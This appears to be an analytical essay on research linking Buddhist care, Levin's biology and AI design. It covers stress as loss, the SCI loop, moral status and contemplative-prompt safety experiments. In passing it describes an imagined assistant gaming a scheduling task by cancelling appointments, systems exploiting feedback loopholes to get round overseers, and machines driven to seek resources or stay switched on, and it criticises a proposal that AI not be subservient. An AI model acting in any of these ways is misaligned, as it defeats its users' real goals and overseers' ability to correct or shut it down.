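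The argument could be repaired simply by separating the beings an agent cares about from the outcomes it prefers, but the paper doesn't do this. An agent that valued all outcomes equally would have no reason to do anything, but a bodhisattva can value all beings equally and still strongly prefer outcomes in which they flourish. However, if the reach of an agent's concern is separate from its preferences, a cruel agent's concern could also have unlimited reach.

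### Rival vows and Māra

Doctor and colleagues argue that other universal vows produce less intelligence than the bodhisattva's. They first imagine someone who vows to know everything throughout time and space. An agent's light cone covers what it tries to modify as well as what it measures, and wanting only to know things includes no drive to modify them. They tentatively suggest that such a quest may become so passive that it defeats itself. But finding things out often means changing them. Chemists mix substances and biologists cut up flatworms, so anyone who seriously wanted to know everything would intervene constantly.

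"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" next considers a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for personal pleasure. It argues that this ambition is narrower than it looks, because one person's desires are limited and fairly predictable, while a bodhisattva has to learn the needs of infinitely many different beings. The tyrant's aim is probably duller, but a simple aim can require great intelligence, as it does in chess. To subjugate everyone, the tyrant would have to anticipate how each of them would resist.

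Māra is a harder case. He appears in Buddhist scripture as an evil deity who tries to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening, and also as a general principle of evil and deception. "Biology, Buddhism, and AI" suggests counterparts in physics, such as entropy and the finite speed of light, that hold back everything an agent tries to do. Māra wants nothing for himself, only to prevent the awakening of every being, so his concern extends as far as the bodhisattva's. The paper's reply is that he merely wants beings to go on suffering as they do now, and that maintaining the status quo takes far less measurement and modification than endless transformation.

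Secretorum's *The Asymmetry* uses this contrast to explain why evil is shallow. One of its examples is Tolkien's Sauron, who never suspects that his enemies might destroy the Ring, because he can't conceive of motives beyond domination and fear. Malice may well narrow the imagination in this way, but the light cone model doesn't imply that it must.

The paper's own biology counts against the reply about Māra. Its basic example of intelligent activity is homeostasis, which means keeping something the same while conditions change. If bodhisattvas keep finding new ways to help beings awaken, Māra has to understand each new method well enough to block it. The reply also doesn't cover a malevolent agent with no attachment to the status quo. Such an agent might vow to discover what each being would find most painful, inflict it, and keep inventing new torments. The light cone model gives no reason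 to rank this agent below a bodhisattva, since it would need to know every being's desires just as thoroughly and its work would never end.

"Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence" could exclude this agent by counting only the relief of other beings' stress as intelligence. The link between intelligence and kindness would then be true by definition, and it would not help predict how a highly capable agent will behave. The paper's account of cooperation is a better answer. Caring agents can join with others to form larger and more capable systems, while a tormentor's victims will try to escape or fight back. Care may therefore have an advantage in the long run. But rulers have also built large and effective organisations by force, so evidence is needed to establish how large that advantage is and whether it always exists.

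### Does emptiness fit the biology?

Secretorum asks who takes the vow, and for whom, if there are no selves. The essay concludes that the paper's argument needs God. Buddhist philosophers have a more modest answer. They often hold that persons exist conventionally, as Harris (2018) explains in *Promising Across Lives to Save Non-Existent Beings*. On this view a person, like Nāgasena's chariot, is nothing more than the parts but is real enough to make a vow or receive help. Berryman and colleagues add that someone can internalise a vow and act on it without any idea of a persisting self.

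A conventional person has much in common with a self in Levin's sense, since both are made of parts, change, and have no exact boundary. For the Buddhists Harris discusses, that boundary depends partly on language and social custom, while for Levin it depends on which description best helps an experimenter predict and influence the system. The bodhisattva's commitment also extends over many lives. Harris thinks it plausible to speak of the same person across them because Buddhists believe that deep emotional and intellectual habits continue, though the body and ordinary memories do not. Levin's biology offers no parallel, because even if a moth remembers what it learned as a caterpillar, living tissue connects the two.

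Doctor and colleagues report the Buddhist view that the single, lasting, controlling self is a mere appearance that causes nothing. This is compatible with Levin's claim that larger selves do things, such as building a limb, because a collective of cells is neither single nor lasting. Emptiness doesn't take away the collective's effects, either. *Intersubjectivity as an antidote to stress* quotes the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa (1357–1419) to the effect that a thing can lack intrinsic existence and still function.

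Emergence, the idea that parts give rise to a new whole, causes more trouble. *Knowing the Knowing. Non-dual Meditative Practice From an Enactive Perspective* argues that the idea is incoherent, using the traditional Buddhist argument that nothing is truly one or truly many. A tissue isn't truly one thing, because it has parts. It isn't truly many things either, because each part has parts of its own, and we never reach the basic units that "many" would require. If emergence means that independently real cells produce an independently real larger self, a Madhyamaka philosopher has to reject it. Levin can keep emergence as a description that is useful in some contexts and to some observers, which is close to how he already treats agency.

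The framework is compatible with Madhyamaka, but that provides little support for either, because Madhyamaka philosophers can accept almost any successful science as conventionally true, including a biology that never mentions the goals of cells.

The step from emptiness to care is less secure. Doctor and colleagues describe it as a traditional view that insight into no-self leads to equal concern for everyone. Śāntideva's verses on exchanging self and other are a classic source for this idea. In *The Śāntideva Passage*, Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) describe the verses as much debated, with three reasonable interpretations. Harris (2011) argued in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* that accepting no-self does not rationally commit anyone to altruism. He later revised his reading of the verses and offered Śāntideva a reply in the chapter *Altruism in the charnel ground* (2018).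 *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* lists boundless care as a separate principle because emptiness may not ensure benevolence by itself.

The biology doesn't fill this gap. According to the paper, cells joined by gap junctions cooperate only because their self has grown. A larger self still has others outside it, so a body whose cells cooperate perfectly will still kill bacteria and eat other animals. A bodhisattva is supposed to care for others without absorbing them into a larger self, having seen that no self, large or small, deserves special treatment. The paper describes oneself and all others as "ultimately of the same identity", which the idea of emptiness suggests should mean that everyone equally lacks a fixed identity, not that everyone is part of one enormous organism.

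## What does the collaboration propose for AI, and has any of it been tested?

A model of intelligence that covers cells, people and bodhisattvas should also apply to machines. Doctor and colleagues call the bodhisattva vow "a practical design principle" for building new kinds of minds, and later in the 2022 paper they describe stress and care in machine-learning terms.

### Stress as loss

Most machine-learning systems learn by making a number smaller or larger. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, and a loss function measures how far the system's answer is from the right one. For example, if a program given a photograph of a cat puts the probability of a cat at 60%, and the right answer is 1, a loss function that squares the error gives (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Training adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the loss, which is down to 0.01 by the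 time the program answers 90%. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn more reward.

Doctor and colleagues treat loss as the counterpart of stress in living things, and negative reward as equivalent to it. They extend the comparison to programs that group unlabelled data by minimising an objective function, and to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the candidates that score best on a "fitness function".

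The comparison with stress works better for loss than for reward. A loss of zero means the system has reached its target, but reward often has no known maximum. A program that scores 400 points in a game may be close to the best possible score or far from it. Regret, which machine-learning researchers define as the best achievable reward minus the reward the system actually gets, matches stress more closely. Lowering regret and raising reward call for the same behaviour, but only regret is a gap between a current state and an optimal one.

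It also matters whether the gap is in the system itself or only in its training procedure. A cell's stress is part of its own chemistry and lasts as long as the mismatch does. An image classifier's loss belongs to the training procedure, which compares the classifier's answers with labels that engineers chose. That comparison stops when training ends, so the finished classifier sorts photographs with no gap to close. Thermostats are more like cells in this respect, and so are AI agents that write code, run tests on it and try again until the tests pass, since these agents themselves check how many tests are still failing.

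If lowering a loss counts as relieving stress, every trained system has some care, and "care drives intelligence" means little more than that training needs an objective. Doctor and colleagues go further, suggesting that artificial general intelligence might require a radical expansion of goals, built around care for the relief of stress. Developers have mostly kept using ordinary losses and rewards, yet *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as approaching and possibly exceeding human-level performance on many benchmarks. A defender of the stronger claim could point out that developers also reward models for answers that people prefer, which makes other people's satisfaction part of the goal. But models get much of their ability from predicting text and solving problems with checkable answers, and neither task involves anyone's welfare.

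### Passing stress to a machine

Doctor and colleagues also describe how one system can take on another's stress. System A signals its stress, and system B responds with behaviour that reduces it. The two need a protocol for encoding and reading the signal so that B's response is one that reduces A's stress.

For example, a clinic manager finds six double bookings in next week's calendar. Her stress, in the technical sense, is the gap between this calendar and one without clashes. She asks an AI assistant to fix them. The assistant adopts zero clashes as its own target and starts moving appointments. After five moves, one clash is left because neither patient can come at another time. The assistant reports this to the manager, which returns part of the stress to her in a form she can act on. She phones a colleague who can see one of the patients, and this closes the gap for both her and the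 assistant.

The transfer can also go wrong. If the assistant cancels six appointments, it brings the number of clashes to zero but leaves the manager worse off. It has reduced the signal of stress instead of the stress itself. Laukkonen and colleagues mention a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system can find loopholes to get around its overseers.

Doctor and colleagues think protocols like this could be a foundation for artificial "Bodhisattva agents". That seems optimistic, because a simple scheduling program with fixed rules could give the manager the same help, and few people would credit it with concern for her. In Shreesha and Levin's simulation, cells have a reason to respond to a neighbour's leaked stress because it raises their own, whereas an assistant needs only an instruction. Stress transfer can explain how an agent finds out what someone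 else needs, but an artificial bodhisattva would also have to look for needs that nobody had signalled and keep helping without being asked.

### The stress-care-intelligence loop

The second joint paper puts this exchange into a general model of agency. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, to describe how a living cell keeps making the parts and the boundary that make it a cell. *Poiesis* is the making of something else, as when a carpenter makes a table. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* traces the move from poiesis to autopoiesis through the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the later enactivist tradition, which understands mind through a living being's activity in its surroundings. Witkowski and his co-authors then propose the SCI loop, which they apply equally to biological, technological and hybrid systems.

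In the version on Buddhistdoor Global, the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. The system perceives a mismatch between how things are and how they should be. This is stress.
2. The system is concerned to resolve the mismatch. This is care.
3. Care activates intelligence, and the system looks for a way to resolve the mismatch.
4. The result changes what the system perceives next, and the loop begins again.

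How the loop develops depends on how the system responds to stress. A system that looks for new stress to deal with becomes more intelligent, one that only maintains the status quo stays as it is, and one that avoids stress becomes less intelligent. The clinic manager could fix each week's clashes as they come up, or she could take on the harder problem of finding out why they keep happening, which would teach her more about the clinic. Loops don't need a permanent self to hold them together, and they can split or merge. The manager and the assistant, for example, might count as one loop while they work on the calendar and as two afterwards.

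The rule about seeking out stress is the most testable part of the model, and it has some merit. A chess program that trains against ever stronger copies of itself keeps facing new problems and keeps improving, though it doesn't care about anyone. This supports the idea that challenges develop intelligence, but not that compassion does.

The care step is harder to test, because the Buddhistdoor Global article counts ignoring stress as a way of caring about it. If acting on a problem and ignoring it both count as care, no observation could show intelligence without care. A testable version would have to define in advance what counts as indifference.

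*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* also treats the perceived mismatch between what is and what should be as evidence of an intrinsic link between ontology, the study of what exists, and ethics. But "should" has two meanings here, a standard for success and a moral obligation. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a state it "should" be in, and a guided missile "should" hit its target, because somebody built those standards into the system. The loop doesn't settle whether anyone ought to fire the missile.

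### Technology as a partner

Witkowski and his co-authors conclude that technology is a partner in a rich relationship with humans and that people should not see it as a mere tool. They propose integration and mutual respect as the default, with neither side subservient to the other. Their evidence is that stress passes in both directions, as it did between the manager and the assistant.

Two-way stress transfer is too common to establish a partnership. When a car's oil runs low, a warning light comes on and the driver adds more. The car has transferred its stress to the driver, who has relieved it, but the car is still a tool. A partner presumably needs interests of its own, or at least goals that it can weigh against ours. Some AI agents may come closer to this than a car does, but that would need evidence in each case, and to make mutual respect the default is to assume it from the start.

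The proposal also has consequences for safety. Engineers who can correct an AI system or switch it off keep it subservient in an obvious sense, and they keep this control because they can't yet be sure what it will do. The Buddhistdoor Global article objects that aligning AI with human values assumes humanity has a coherent set of them, although people often disagree and have a poor record of caring for one another. It proposes a bodhisattva-like system whose main features are universal compassion and a drive to keep expanding its knowledge. The system would act "fearlessly", without giving ultimate priority to any particular being.

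But replacing human values with universal compassion doesn't remove the disagreement. A system that cares equally about everyone still has to decide what to do when a farmer wants to drain a marsh and the birds need it wet. It also needs some idea of what flourishing is, which people disagree about too, and if its idea is wrong, fearlessness makes matters worse.

### Was a bodhisattva agent ever built?

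Speakers at the May 2023 workshop "Building Bodhisattvas" may have discussed how to build a bodhisattva-like agent, but The Levin Lab lists only a 68-minute recording, without a summary. The later article of the same title describes the agent's character but gives no architecture, training data or reward function for producing it, and describes its own reflections as preliminary.

The second grant aimed only to "advance development" of such an agent, not to build one, and Templeton World Charity Foundation reports no outcome. No implementation by the group, or test of one, has come to light.

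A third joint text, *Selves as Perspectives* (Doctor, Witkowski, Colognese and colleagues, 2025), is a preprint with Levin as its last author. It describes selves as perspectives that differ only in the objects they perceive. These objects include the physical world and a "putative space of patterns", some of which are minds. The joint work therefore now includes Levin's Platonic space, though only as a possibility. The preprint claims to open pathways to artificial general intelligence, but it is still only a theory of the resulting agents, which it says would be capable "in principle" of responding to stress with universal care.

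Levin's own work on AI covers much more than care. In Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he argues that "machine" and "mind" were never clear categories and that we should think of them as ways for systems to relate to one another. He calls large language models chimeras and places them on a continuum of hybrids with people who have insulin pumps and cochlear implants. He has also worked on AI's risks. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* lists a 2025 paper, with several psychiatric researchers, on whether everyday AI may be fuelling psychosis, and a 2026 paper on language models as a "cognitive virus". Two more 2026 papers, with Benjamin Lyons and Léo Pio-Lopez, are about alignment, and one applies ideas from cancer and homeostasis.

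### Does care determine what we owe a being?

To decide how to treat a being, Doctor and colleagues propose looking at how much care it can show towards others, either now or as a latent potential. If "machine" and "person" are not crisp categories, we can't use them to decide how to treat a being that falls between them. The paper imagines a spouse who has a kidney replaced by an engineered one, which presumably changes nobody's obligations. It then imagines replacing several organs, part of the brain and finally all of it, with every function preserved. No step turns a person into a robot, so Doctor and colleagues conclude that neither material nor origin can determine what we owe someone. They also reject scores on problem-solving tests, since machines can do well on those.

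The capacity to suffer is the obvious rival criterion, and it is missing from this argument. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or speak. On that view, we owe a lobster some protection from boiling water even if it has never cared about another lobster. A newborn baby doesn't care about others yet either. The argument can cover the baby because of its potential to care, but it can't cover someone whose brain damage has permanently destroyed their concern for other people, even though that person can still be in pain and we still have to relieve it.

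The two tests also give different results in the opposite case. A hypothetical system might manage flood defences for a whole continent, constantly predict where people are in danger, and feel nothing. By the definitions in the joint papers, it would have an enormous range of care. If care determines moral duty, we would owe this system a great deal, even though nothing we did could be bad for it from its own point of view.

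Care has a practical advantage, because researchers can observe what a system spends energy on, while suffering in an unfamiliar body may be very hard to detect. Care is also a sensible guide to whom we can trust. Doctor and colleagues ask what relationship we can have with a being and what duty we have towards it, and care is a much better answer to the first question than to the second. We may reasonably refuse to live with someone who cares about nobody, but that gives us no right to hurt him.

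The Buddhist position is close to Bentham's here. The bodhisattva vows to help all *sentient* beings, regardless of how compassionate they are. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* describes machine ethics as drawing mainly on Western theories that may overlook subjective experience and suffering. A test based on care alone could overlook them too. Levin has at least discussed artificial suffering. The Levin Lab lists a 2024 conversation on it with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating such suffering.

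### Experiments with contemplative prompts

The closest thing to a test of the group's ideas comes from other researchers, Laukkonen and colleagues, who propose giving AI systems four principles drawn from Buddhist practice. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own processes and the consequences of one's actions. Emptiness means treating goals and beliefs as approximate and dependent on context. Non-duality means loosening the boundary between self and other. Boundless care means concern for the flourishing of all beings without preference, and for this principle they cite the 2022 joint paper. They argue that principles built into how a system understands the world will hold up better than rules imposed from outside, particularly once the system is more intelligent than its overseers.

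In a pilot test, the team prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reflect on the principles and scored its responses on AILuminate, a benchmark for how safely a model handles hazardous requests. The prompts improved its performance, particularly in combination. The version of the paper titled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* reports an improvement of d = 0.96 and adds a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which cooperation and joint reward rose by d = 7 or more.

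The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.96 means the average prompted response scores higher than about 83% of unprompted ones, which is a large improvement. A *d* of 7 means the two sets of scores barely overlap. Effects of that size are almost unheard of in studies of people, who differ a lot from one another. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt may differ very little, and a small spread makes *d* very large. The figure therefore reflects how consistently the prompt changed the model's choices more than how much good it did.

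The prompt changed the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma test by making the other player's points count, so the result doesn't show a gain in intelligence. In a typical version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A model that counts the other player's points as well as its own will cooperate, because cooperation always raises the joint total. Against an opponent who always defects, that model earns nothing, while one that counts only its own points earns 1 point a round.

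The safety result has a similar limitation, since whether a model refuses a dangerous request doesn't measure how well it can solve problems. Both results also have a simpler explanation. A language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing how compassionate people talk and behave, and a prompt about compassion makes it more likely to produce that sort of text. A prompt about professional ethics or Quaker teachings might work just as well. Researchers would need to compare the care prompt with others of the same length and seriousness to link the effect to care in particular. They would also need to measure performance on difficult problems unrelated to kindness to link care to intelligence.

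A short prompt that makes a model safer is still useful, whatever the reason it works. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest deeper changes, such as writing the principles into a "constitution" that a model uses to criticise its own answers, or rewarding reasoning that follows those principles.

### Can something care if it has nothing to lose?

Some critics would say that no prompt or reward could make a language model care. Many enactivists think things matter to an organism because it has to keep producing itself or die. Food is good for a bacterium whether or not anyone has labelled it so. A language model has no such stake in anything, and its goals come from the people who train it. If care depends on this kind of self-maintenance, today's models don't care about anything, even though they can describe care very well.

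The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, answers it by designing a robot. The robot runs on sunlight and moves towards light when its charge is low. Magnets hold its parts together, so it falls apart if the power fails. It detects its faults, orders replacement parts, rejects fakes and fits the good ones. The robot relies on deliveries, but Schwitzgebel points out that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids their bodies can't make. He sees no obstacle in principle to building such a machine with standard tools, and suggests that it would be autopoietic in a minimal sense.

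He concedes that a human body maintains itself at several levels (its cells, its organs and the whole person), while his robot does so at only one, but he doubts that this matters for autopoiesis. It would matter more to Levin, whose account of larger selves depends on parts that solve problems of their own. The robot is also hypothetical and very unlike a chatbot, so it counts against the claim that machines *can't* maintain themselves, but not against the claim that present language models *don't*.

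A real need to survive would, by itself, only make a machine concerned for itself. A robot that must find power and spare parts to keep running has a reason to compete for them, and Laukkonen and colleagues list the pursuit of resources among the main dangers of highly capable AI. If machines need something to lose before they can care, building a caring machine requires first building one that tries to stay switched on.

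The joint work offers two ways around this problem. Doctor and colleagues note that many artificial systems rely on people to maintain them, and suggest treating the system and its maintainer as a single whole. That whole has something to lose, but the human may supply all of its care. *Selves as Perspectives* more boldly proposes routes to general intelligence that, at crucial points, don't depend on the cycles of self-construction found in evolution. This avoids the danger of a machine fighting for its survival, but is in tension with the 2023 paper, which took self-production as its starting point.

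Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) raises a difficulty that self-maintenance wouldn't solve. It contrasts the drive to optimise with the human capacity to ask what is worth doing and which tasks are worth automating. A loss function leaves no room for this question because it already specifies an answer. The clinic's assistant can find the best calendar, but somebody has to decide whether the clinic should be seeing so many patients in a day. Doctor and his co-authors would probably agree, since they too contrast care with the pursuit of predefined goals. But they also compare stress with loss, and a system that only minimises a loss is pursuing a goal that someone else defined. An artificial bodhisattva would have to question its own objective, and its builders would need a way to make sure it did so well.
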